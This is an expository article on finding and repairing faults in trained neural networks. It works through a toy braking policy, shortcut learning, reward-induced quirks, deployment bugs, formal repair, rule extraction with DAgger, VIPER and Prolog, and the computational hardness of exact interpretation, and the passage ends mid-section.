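# Automated debugging of neural networks: finding and repairing faults in decision policies learned from data

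## What counts as a bug in a trained network

Automated debugging of neural networks is the study of methods for finding out why a trained network makes a wrong decision and correcting it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions. A training procedure sets those numbers from examples, and the trained network can then classify images, steer vehicles or write text. Researchers use several names for this work, including repair, fixing and, for the early tool MODE, model debugging. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 36 methods for correcting wrong predictions. About seven in ten had appeared at software engineering or formal methods venues, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from those fields.

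Programmers debug ordinary software by reproducing the failure, locating the faulty lines, changing them and running the tests again. This works because somebody wrote the program's logic, so a wrong result can be traced to specific lines of source code. A trained network's logic is learned from data and stored as numbers. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) observed in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that the code that builds a network can be free of bugs while the network still misbehaves because of poor training settings or an unrepresentative training set.

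### A policy small enough to read

A network consists of successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Training sets both the weights and the constants, and "weights" usually refers to both. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For any input, some ReLUs pass their number on and the rest output 0. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call this combination the activation pattern. A ReLU network computes a single linear formula for all inputs that share a pattern.

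Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs an example through the network, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which shows the direction to change each weight to lower the loss. The program moves each weight a small step in that direction and repeats the cycle many times. No step in this procedure takes into account why an answer is right.

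A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action. One way to obtain a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy an expert. Given N recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and the expert's action aᵢ, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L(π) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

where π is the policy and ℓ the loss on a single example. Once training is over, the policy acts by itself: it observes, acts, observes the changed situation and acts again. One such run from a starting state to the end is a rollout.

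Take a policy that decides whether a car should brake. It observes the car's speed v, the distance d to the car in front, and a number b, which is 1 when the lead car's brake light is on and 0 when it is off. It computes

y = relu(v − d) + 3·relu(b) − 2

and brakes if y is above 0. The units are such that the car should brake when v − d is at least 1 and should not brake when v − d is 0 or less. In between, either action will do. The requirement makes no mention of the light. In the training data, however, drivers braked almost only when the light was on.

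| v | d | b | y | The policy | The right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | brakes | brake |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | does not brake | do not brake |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | does not brake | brake |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | brakes | do not brake |

The first two rows resemble the training data, and the policy handles both correctly. In the third row it fails to brake, and in the fourth it brakes unnecessarily. In the formula, y is never below 1 when the light is on, so the policy brakes at any speed and any distance. When the light is off, it brakes only if v − d exceeds 2, but it should brake whenever v − d is at least 1. A reader can find these faults by eye because the formula has so few numbers, whereas SqueezeNet, an image classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur use as an example, has 727,626 of them.

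### Where ordinary debugging loses its footing

Deciding whether a trained network has a bug takes some judgement. In ordinary software, a single mismatch between the actual and the expected output establishes a bug. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, point out that this does not hold for networks, because no trained classifier is right on every input and a wrong classification may be normal for a sound network. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) likewise notes that not all tests pass. A wrong answer counts as a bug only if it violates some statement of what the network must do. The braking policy has such a statement, but many image classifiers have only a set of labelled test images.

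A wrong decision is usually easy to reproduce. The braking policy, for example, gives −1 at v = 3, d = 2, b = 0 every time. The origin of the fault is harder to reproduce because training involves chance. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) note in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* that retraining can give varying results. A second network trained with the same program and data may lack the failure or have a different one.

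Neural networks complicate locating the fault more than any other step of debugging. A programmer can stop an ordinary program at a breakpoint and follow its branches, but a network's decisions depend on weights and activation functions instead of branches, and each weight affects many decisions. The 3 in the braking policy causes the needless braking in the fourth row of the table, but it is also the only reason the policy correctly brakes in the first row. Changing a weight to fix one decision can therefore break another. Lowering the 3 to 2 corrects the fourth row and keeps the first row correct, but lowering it to 1 reduces y in the first row to 0, so the car no longer brakes there. Software engineers call this a regression, meaning that a change makes the system mishandle an input it used to handle correctly. In a large network, nobody can tell from the edit which inputs it will affect,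 so retesting has to cover many inputs besides the one that failed.

### Four sources of failure

The braking policy learned the wrong rule from its training data. It is a variant of an example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two copies of a network that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One copy receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only the masked version drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is already on. A feature like this light, which predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it, is usually called a shortcut.

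Experiments by de Haan and colleagues show why routine testing misses shortcuts. They added the previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks and video games. Policies trained with and without this addition predicted held-out expert actions almost without error, but those with it either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse. Testing missed the problem because the held-out data came from the same expert and contained the same misleading correlation.

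Researchers disagree somewhat about whether "causal confusion" is the right diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that instead blamed a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those that a policy's own actions lead to. The paper treats the problem, under either name, as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. It also describes a case that more data cannot fix. A small network learns to correct a robot's base policy, and its training target is the operator's action minus the base policy's action. Because the base action is also an input, the network can reproduce that part of the target exactly by copying it.

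Rewards, like demonstrations, can teach a network the wrong rule. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why the company's language models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI had offered users a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal meant to encourage it scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI contrasts this with bugs that appear as a sudden drop in a test score and can be traced to a specific change.

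A network can also fail because it had too little training on some kinds of case. You et al. distinguish data that lacks a type of input from training that had the examples but did not learn them properly. Sotoudeh and Thakur report two examples of the first. A classifier of handwritten digits with 96.5% accuracy fell to 20% on digits behind simulated fog. SqueezeNet, which was 93.6% accurate on a standard image collection, scored 18% on a collection of unusually difficult photographs, where it labeled a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence. The line between under-training and a shortcut is not sharp, because the braking policy's data also lacked enough examples of drivers braking with the light off. But adding foggy digits helps with fog, whereas adding another thousand hours of drivers braking behind lit brake lights would only reinforce the policy's error.

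Conversion can damage a network that was sound when training ended. Most networks go through a converter before they run on a phone or a server, and the converter often stores the weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five public networks with four tools and compared every decision with the original's, on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. The 8-bit conversions of two networks designed for mobile devices lost between 2.57 and 84.25 points of accuracy, which an accuracy test would catch. Four 8-bit conversions of two other image networks stayed within a point of the original's accuracy but changed 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions. Accuracy changed little because the corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. One conversion, for example, corrected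 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Most of the changed decisions had been close calls, such as an image of a dog that the original network scored 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel.

Input handling can do more harm than the conversion itself. In *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026), resizing and cropping the images differently lowered accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times as much as storing the weights in 8 bits. The braking policy would have a similar fault if a new sensor reported distance in feet instead of metres. At v = 5, d = 2, b = 0, the policy brakes, with y = 1. With the new sensor, 2 metres would arrive as roughly 6.6 feet, making v − d negative and lowering y to −2, even though the weights are unchanged.

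Large language models have more places where this kind of damage can occur. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company's Claude models gave worse answers in August and September 2025. One cause was a routing error that sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration, affecting 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour. Another was a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next token (the word or word fragment the model is about to produce). The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were running, which made the failure hard to reproduce. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second round of complaints to the product around the model: a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a caching bug that kept discarding the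 model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt instruction to be brief. Engineers corrected these by reverting settings and fixing code. The weights were not at fault in any of these cases, which is a good reason to compare the deployed network with the original before repairing either.

The training program itself can contain bugs. Wardat and colleagues describe a program posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by a developer whose network would not learn. The program used a loss function unsuited to classification and had no activation functions in its first two layers. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024) reports that mistakes in using the graphics processor, calling libraries or shaping the inputs tend to crash the program, while mistakes in the network's structure or the training settings typically just leave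 accuracy low. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the best specialised debugging tool found on average 31% of the known faults, or 61% once the researchers also accepted alternative fixes. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reached 91%.

These bugs are at the edge of the subject because developers fix them by editing the source code and retraining, and ordinary debugging applies more or less unchanged. You et al. therefore exclude tools for these bugs from their comparison, calling them program repair rather than model repair. The remaining repairs either change the data and retrain the network or change its weights.

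### Stating the repair problem

Let N be the network, θ its weights, X the set of inputs that the specification covers, and S(x) the set of acceptable outputs for an input x. The task is to find a network N′, with weights θ′, that meets the specification and stays close to N:

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to N′(x) ∈ S(x) for every x in X

Sotoudeh and Thakur state the problem similarly and explain why the new weights should stay close to the old ones. A repaired network should handle the inputs in X and similar inputs correctly, but behave as before on dissimilar inputs. The distance between old and new weights is an imperfect proxy for that last goal, since a small change to an influential weight can alter many decisions. Other formulations measure behaviour directly. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) requires that the rate of violations fall below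 a threshold τ and that accuracy on ordinary data drop by no more than a tolerance ε. This suits faults that can be measured as a rate but have no definite list of wrong inputs. It also allows a repair to break some inputs as long as it fixes about as many others.

A repair exists if some new weights give an acceptable output for every input in X. Deciding whether such weights exist is computationally hard, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, traces the difficulty to multiplication. A network with fixed weights multiplies unknown inputs by known numbers, but when the weights are also unknown, its formula contains products of unknowns, and the question belongs to a harder class of problems about real numbers.

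Specifications come in three forms. The simplest lists individual inputs with their acceptable outputs, as in "brake at v = 3, d = 2, b = 0; do not brake at v = 2, d = 2, b = 1". The list is easy to write and to check, but it leaves the correct output for every other input unspecified. Suppose we change the 3 in the braking policy to −1 and the −2 to 0.5. Then y is 1.5 at the first listed input and −0.5 at the second, so the new policy meets the specification. But at v = 2, d = 2, b = 0, which the old policy handled correctly, y is now 0.5, so the car brakes even though the road is clear and no light is in sight.

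A specification over a region closes that gap by covering infinitely many inputs at once. For the braking policy, it requires y > 0 wherever v − d ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0 wherever v − d ≤ 0, for both b = 0 and b = 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur's example is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which must never advise a turn towards an intruder within a certain distance. A region can also be narrow. In their foggy-digit example, it consists of all the images on the line between a clear digit and its foggy version, which amounts to every intermediate thickness of fog. Regions are harder to define for photographs or sentences in general, because nobody has a formula for a set such as all pictures of a squirrel.

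The third form concerns whole runs. For a car, it might require that no rollout from a given set of starting speeds and distances ends in a collision. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) expresses such a requirement in terms of the set of states that the system can reach under its policy. The set is overestimated so that it includes every reachable state, and if it contains no unsafe states, the policy is certified safe. An overlap with the unsafe states does not prove the policy unsafe, because the overestimate may include states that never occur. With a requirement on whole runs, a violation also no longer shows which action was wrong. A car may be going too fast for braking to help by the time the obstacle is close, in which case the decision to change lies many steps earlier, in a state that looked safe.

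## Writing a learned policy out as readable rules

Policy extraction rewrites a trained network's policy as explicit rules, usually a decision tree or a short program, so that a person can look for faults in the rules instead of the weights. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards rather than an expert's examples. Of these papers, 34 build a readable copy of an existing policy, and half of those copies are decision trees. Another 54 train a readable policy from the start, which doesn't help an engineer who needs to debug an existing network.

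### The braking policy as a rule

The braking policy, y = relu(v − d) + 3·relu(b) − 2, is small enough to convert exactly into rules. Its two ReLUs give four activation patterns, each with its own linear formula for y.

| v − d | Brake light | y | The policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | off | −2 | does not brake |
| above 0 | off | v − d − 2 | brakes if v − d exceeds 2 |
| 0 or less | on | 1 | brakes |
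| above 0 | on | v − d + 1 | brakes |

The two rows with the light on lead to the same action, and the two rows with the light off merge because any value of v − d above 2 is also above 0. The policy therefore brakes whenever the light is on, and otherwise only if v − d exceeds 2.

A reader can see both failures in this rule and the range of v − d over which each occurs. With the light off, the car fails to brake whenever v − d is from 1 to 2. With the light on, it brakes needlessly whenever v − d is 0 or less.

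Each additional ReLU can double the number of patterns, so this calculation soon becomes impractical. For larger networks, researchers fit rules to the network's recorded decisions instead.

### Fitting rules to recorded decisions

Papers on extraction call the network the teacher and the set of rules the student. The first step is to run the teacher and record each state it reaches and the action it takes there. A standard algorithm then fits the student to these pairs. For a decision tree, the algorithm keeps splitting the data with yes-or-no tests, such as whether d is below 4, until most states in each final group, or leaf, share an action. Next, the student runs in the environment by itself, and the program records the action the teacher would have taken at each state the student reaches. The program then fits a new student to all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. This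 loop is known as DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

Without the loop, a student learns only from states that the teacher reaches. One small error can take it to a state unlike any it learned from, where it is more likely to err again. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, measured the effect on networks trained to land a simulated spacecraft, using rules at six levels of detail. Students trained without the loop crashed at every level. Their return, the total reward over a rollout, was between −467 and −240, even though the more detailed rules matched the network more often on states the network reached. With the loop, return rose from −201 for the coarsest rules to 155 for the finest, compared with 221 for the network.

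DAgger still treats every wrong action as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, give an example where this fails badly, essentially a long corridor with a large reward behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher starts in the middle, walks left and turns in at the door. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the door, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. Another student always walks right and earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. Choosing the student that agrees most with the teacher would select the one that always walks left.

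Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a weight for each state to the DAgger loop:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards, and V(s) is the expected total reward from following the teacher throughout. The weight is the reward lost by making the worst mistake in that state. In each round, VIPER draws training examples in proportion to their weights and fits a tree to them. Suppose the car loses 100 points for a collision and 1 for a needless stop. A state where only braking prevents a collision then has 100 times the weight of one where the worst mistake is a needless stop, so VIPER uses a small tree's few splits to get the dangerous state right.

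In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. VIPER became popular, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extended it to multiple agents. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not give the best performance for their size.

Many networks have no Q-function from which to compute the weights. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues use the log probability the network assigns to each action, and Garrido-Merchán uses the gap between its two highest action scores. Both substitutes measure the network's confidence, which is only a proxy for how serious an error would be. A dangerous state would get a low weight if a faulty network scored two actions almost equally there.

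### From a network to a Prolog program

Garrido-Merchán extracts policies from networks trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and writes them in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules called clauses. The first stage, extraction, records the network's preferred action in every reachable state, or runs the DAgger loop where there are too many states to list. The second stage, induction, builds an ordered list of clauses one at a time, favouring clauses that cover many of the remaining states and give the network's action in most of them. The first clause whose conditions hold determines the action. In the third stage, expansion, a search program adds, removes and reorders clauses, keeping a change only if it raises the return.

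In DoorKey, one of the test tasks, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. The networks learned on 8×8 grids, and the programs extracted from them had a median of nine clauses. Typical clauses are "if there is a path to the goal, follow it" and "if facing the key, pick it up". Without further training, the programs earned returns of 0.947 on 6×6 grids and 0.988 on 16×16 grids, close to the networks' own 0.950 and 0.978. Decision trees that tested coordinates, such as whether the agent's column is 5 or higher, had a median of more than 350 leaves. They earned exactly 0 on both new sizes, where column 5 is in a different part of the room.

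The features explain the difference, rather than Prolog itself. Decision trees given the same features as the Prolog program, such as which action leads along the shortest path to the key, transferred about as well. Garrido-Merchán wrote these features by hand. One of them runs a complete search for the shortest path around walls, so the nine clauses depend on a navigation routine that did not come from the network. This is a drawback for debugging, because the routine can hide the network's faults. If a network took wrong turns near a certain wall, the clause "follow the path to the key" would replace them with correct ones.

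When the inputs are plain measurements, the rules become threshold tests, such as whether the speed is at least 4. Garrido-Merchán proves how the accuracy of such rules trades off against their number. For example, with the light off, the braking policy brakes when v − d exceeds 2. If speed and distance each vary evenly between 0 and 10, dividing both into ten bins gives 100 squares, and the line v − d = 2 runs diagonally through eight of them. Threshold rules on this grid can assign only one action per square, so they are wrong on half of each of those eight squares, or 4% of all states. With 20 bins, the line crosses 16 of 400 squares, and the error falls to 2%.

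In general, with B bins per feature, the smallest achievable error shrinks at least as fast as 1/B. The number of rules needed for a slanted boundary grows at least in proportion to B^(d−1), where d is now the number of features rather than the distance. With two features, doubling the bins roughly doubles the number of rules. With eight features, as in the spacecraft task, it multiplies the number by about 128. The list fitted to that task stopped at about 300 clauses and matched the network in only about 78% of states.

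A slanted test avoids the staircase of squares, since the single condition v − d > 2 describes the braking boundary exactly. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds trees from such tests, each of which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The leaves contain linear formulas, so a tree can also copy a policy whose output varies continuously, such as how hard to brake. The trees are smaller, but a test that combines many features is harder to read than one that uses a single feature, so the method drops features that contribute little.

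*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) expresses a policy as one short formula instead of a tree. According to the paper, a reader has to trace even a tree with five splits path by path. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, writes the formula. For one simulated grazing creature, the formula amounts to moving towards the most grass if the amount of grass there exceeds the creature's normalised age. It matched the creature's network on about 99% of 512 random inputs.

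### Pruning and repairing the rules

Extracted trees are often too large to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from trees of up to 1,024 leaves and cut them back step by step. Their best-performing method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes a batch of the least visited. It then runs the policy again and keeps the cut only if the tree passes a non-inferiority test, which checks that the return has not fallen by more than a set margin. If a batch fails, the method halves it and tries each half. At step i, the return must be at least

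R_min,i = min(max(R_{i−1} − Δ, Φ), Γ)

where R_{i−1} is the return after the previous step, Δ the largest drop allowed in one step and Φ the lowest acceptable return overall. Γ is the original return minus Δ, which stops an unusually good run from raising the bar. Suppose the original tree earns 500, with Δ = 10 and Φ = 450. The first pruned tree must earn 490. If it earns 492, the next one needs only 482, so small losses can accumulate until the return reaches 450.

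On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, one such step cut a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. In a version of the spacecraft task, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 89.8% of the network's return and one with 32 leaves earned 78.4%. The 32-leaf tree is far easier to read, but pruning by visits may remove branches that an engineer needs to see. If the braking policy rarely met a state with the light off and v − d above 2, deleting the branch for that state might hardly change the average return, but the car would then brake only in response to the light.

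Readable rules can also be easier to repair than the network. Garrido-Merchán tested the expansion stage on a second key-and-door task, small enough to calculate returns exactly, with 15 networks whose training had stopped early. The programs extracted from them earned a typical return of 0.603. After at most two edits each, 14 reached the best possible return, 0.812, and the other reached 0.811. For three of the programs, the search had to evaluate between 57 and 98 candidates. Anthropic's language model Claude then read the same three programs and found that the clause for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent without the key got stuck there. Claude's four proposed edits all passed the test, and the three programs reached the best possible return. The diagnosis depended on having readable clauses, though three programs are a small sample.

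*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of repair the whole training method. Its rule base starts empty rather than coming from a network, and a language model proposes additions after reading records of failed rollouts. A separate program checks that each proposal is well formed and then tests it. An edit is kept only if the targeted cases improve and a protected set of other cases gets no worse. An edit that leaves the success rate unchanged can also pass if it improves a measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions. After training, an ordinary program executes the rules without a language model.

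In one failure, an agent carried an object to a closed cabinet and repeatedly tried to put it inside. The repair added a rule telling the agent to open the container if it has reached its destination, is holding the object and finds the container closed. The edit had to improve those cases without affecting open containers or ones that cannot be opened. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, three rounds of editing added 13 rules and raised success from 0% to 100%. The first round fixed all 41 tasks that involved only moving objects, the second all 18 that required a lamp, and the third all 75 that involved cleaning, heating or cooling. These add up to the 134 games used for the final score, so the result may reflect the repair of known failures more than performance on new games. The method also needs a list of the objects present and their condition, and a set of ready-made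 actions, so the rules would not cover faults in a robot's vision or movements.

### Deploying the rules or returning to the network

An engineer who has extracted and corrected a set of rules can deploy them in place of the network. For the braking policy, the corrected rule could be "brake if v − d exceeds 0.5", which meets the specification and ignores the light. Bastani and colleagues similarly repaired a 31-node tree extracted from a network that played a simplified Pong. The tree played perfectly in trial runs, but a program that searches for counterexamples found that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball starting near the edge of the screen. The researchers added a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that situation, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

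Deploying the rules in place of the network can reduce performance. In tests by Ringer and Tokic, the unpruned tree for a simulated running robot scored 5,023 points against the network's 8,898, and the tree for a walking robot scored 1,815 against 3,917. The rules also need inputs a person can understand. VIPER's tree for the original Pong used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, whereas the network used the screen image. Replacing that network would require another program to extract those numbers from the image.

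The alternative is to keep the network and use the rules only to diagnose it. Any fault found in the rules then has to be confirmed on the network, because the student may have introduced it. In the simplified Pong, for example, the network did not have the fault that Bastani and colleagues found in its tree, though they could not tell whether the network failed elsewhere. For the braking policy, one calculation confirms the fault. The rule predicts that the car will not brake at v = 3, d = 2, b = 0, and the network's output there is −1.

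Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied the same check to policies for groups of five to seven simulated drones. Trees fitted to the raw observations matched the networks on only 78.2% of decisions. Features designed for the task raised the match to 97.9%, but each tree had about 1,800 leaves or more, too many to read in full. A verification program calculated from the trees that the probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Because the trees did not match the networks exactly, this figure did not automatically apply to the networks, so Farooq and Iqbal also ran the networks in simulation. The safety results differed from the calculated ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also returned to the original network, using the rules they had extracted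 to improve its policy.

### What fidelity leaves out

A diagnosis is useful only if the student has the same faults as the network. Students are usually measured by fidelity, the share of states in which they choose the network's action, but high fidelity does not guarantee good performance. On CartPole, one of Garrido-Merchán's student policies, with nine clauses, agreed with the network on about 90% of states but earned about 210 points to the network's 490, because its small errors added up over the long balancing task. On DoorKey, the Prolog program transferred as well as the trees using the same features, despite its lower fidelity (0.907 against about 0.987). *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in tasks that involve predicting a number. Linear models that closely matched a network's outputs predicted less accurately than the network, and sometimes less accurately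 than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Garrido-Merchán gives an exact formula for the difference in return:

J(teacher) − J(student) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ p(s) · A(s)

The sum runs over the states where the two disagree. J is the return, p(s) is the share of time the teacher spends in state s, and A(s) is how much better the teacher's action would be there than the student's. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and later visits count for less in p(s). Fidelity measured on the teacher's states depends only on p(s), not A(s), so a disagreement that causes a crash counts the same as one that makes no difference. Assuming the largest possible A(s) everywhere does not help much. In one set of tests, it gave a limit of about 990 on a difference that was actually 0.07.

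Even a student that matches the network in both fidelity and return can hide a fault if the failing cases are rare. Suppose that in the braking policy's record of 1,000 states, the light is on exactly when v − d is at least 1, and the network brakes in exactly those states. The rules "brake if the light is on" and "brake if v − d is at least 1" then both have perfect fidelity. The second rule is correct, so an engineer who extracted it would conclude that the network had learned the right policy.

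Suppose we now replace ten of the states with exceptions, five with the light off at v − d = 1.5 and five with the light on at v − d = −1. The network gets all ten wrong and the second rule gets them right, so the two disagree on all ten, but the rule's fidelity is still 99%. All of the network's failures are in the remaining 1%, so each disagreement deserves inspection.

Without those exceptions in the record, the engineer has to create them. Switching the light in each recorded state and querying the network again would quickly show which of the two rules the network follows. ORCAID does something similar when it collects data, adding random noise to the continuous features of typical states before querying the network. It leaves yes-or-no features unchanged, so for the braking policy it would vary the speed and distance but not the light. This could expose the fault in states where v −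 d is close to the braking threshold, but the data would never include a car far behind a slower one with its light reading reversed.

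## Why most networks cannot be written out in full

Rules fitted to a network's recorded decisions can miss its faults. An exact translation would include them, and every ReLU network can be translated exactly into a list of all its activation patterns with their linear formulas. The braking policy's list had four entries, but for most networks the list would be far too long to write out, and there are other obstacles besides length.

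### Counting the linear pieces

Each ReLU in the first layer divides the space of inputs in two, depending on whether it outputs 0. The braking policy has three inputs, and its two ReLUs switch at v = d and at b = 0, which cuts the space into four regions. A third ReLU can cut all four in two, making eight. A fourth cannot reach all eight with one flat cut, so the total rises to at most 15. In general, one layer of n ReLUs with k inputs produces at most

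R(n, k) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. For 100 ReLUs, the limit is 166,751 regions with three inputs and about 19 trillion with ten.

Adding layers raises the maximum number of straight pieces much faster than adding ReLUs to a single layer. For example, a layer of two ReLUs can compute t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5). As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. Feeding t into a second copy of the layer gives a graph with two peaks and four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty layers, with 40 ReLUs in total, give 1,048,576 pieces, whereas 40 ReLUs in a single layer give at most 41.

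With L layers of n ReLUs each, the number of regions is at most R(n, k)^L, because each layer cuts an existing region into at most R(n, k) parts. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some choice of weights gives at least ⌊n/k⌋^(k(L−1)) · R(n, k) regions, where ⌊n/k⌋ is n/k rounded down. If each layer has at least twice as many ReLUs as there are inputs, this lower bound grows exponentially with depth.

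Trained networks have far fewer activation patterns than the maximum. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that with random starting weights, the number of patterns is on average at most roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. In the paper's experiments, training did not change this much. The example above suggests why. If we halve its weights, so that t(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), the output peaks at 0.5. The second ReLU in every later layer then always outputs 0, so twenty layers have two pieces instead of a million. The number of pieces doubles with each layer only if every layer stretches its output back over the full range. Random weights rarely do this, and lowering the loss seldom requires it.

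Even so, image networks have too many regions to list. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and if the pixels can take any value, almost any weights for a first layer of just 100 ReLUs give 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰. Real pictures occupy only a tiny fraction of these regions, and neighbouring regions often lead to the same decision, as they did in the braking policy. A much shorter list might therefore be enough, although Garrido-Merchán's bound shows that the number of threshold rules can grow just as badly. Most large language models do not have linear regions, because they use smooth activation functions and multiply activations together.

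### Questions that are hard to compute

Even if a shorter description exists, a program still has to find it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how much computation it takes to answer exact questions about a classifier whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1.

The braking policy can illustrate these questions, although its speeds and distances are not binary. It brakes at v = 3, d = 2, b = 1, and changing only the light reverses the decision. When the light is on, the policy brakes at any speed and distance. Barceló and colleagues call a set of features whose values guarantee the decision a sufficient reason. One can also fix some features and count how often the policy brakes as the others vary. With the light off, and speed and distance each varying evenly between 0 and 10, it brakes in 32% of states.

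| Question | Decision tree | Single linear rule | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features settle the decision? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Does any set of at most k features settle it? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs get a 1? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

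"Easy" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still. The last row slightly understates how much harder networks are than linear rules, because a program can efficiently approximate the count for a linear rule but, under standard assumptions, not for a network.

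The difficulty arises because networks can encode logic. For inputs of 0 and 1, relu(1 − x) computes "not x" and relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". Any logical formula can be built as a network from these pieces. Suppose such a network outputs 0 on one input, and an engineer wants to know whether it outputs 0 on every input of 0s and 1s. It does only if no input makes the formula true, and deciding that is a classic hard problem.

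Finding circuits is similarly hard. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour, such as closing a bracket. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search are intractable for ReLU networks, and that some remain so even when an approximate answer is acceptable. It also identifies less ambitious questions that a computer can answer efficiently.

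All these results concern the worst case. No known method is fast on a network built to encode a difficult formula, but one may be fast on a network trained to recognise squirrels. Short explanations are also quick to find when they exist. With 100 binary features, testing every change to one feature takes 100 runs of the network, and testing every pair takes another 4,950. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not measure how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Complexity theory therefore rules out a fast method that works on every network, but an engineer with one network to fix may still find a fast method that works on that network.

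### One function, many sets of weights

Exact reading is also complicated by the fact that different weights can produce the same function. The braking policy has two hidden units, and we can write it in at least three ways:

y = relu(v − d) + 3·relu(b) − 2

y = 3·relu(b) + relu(v − d) − 2

y = relu(v − d) + 0.5·relu(6b) − 2

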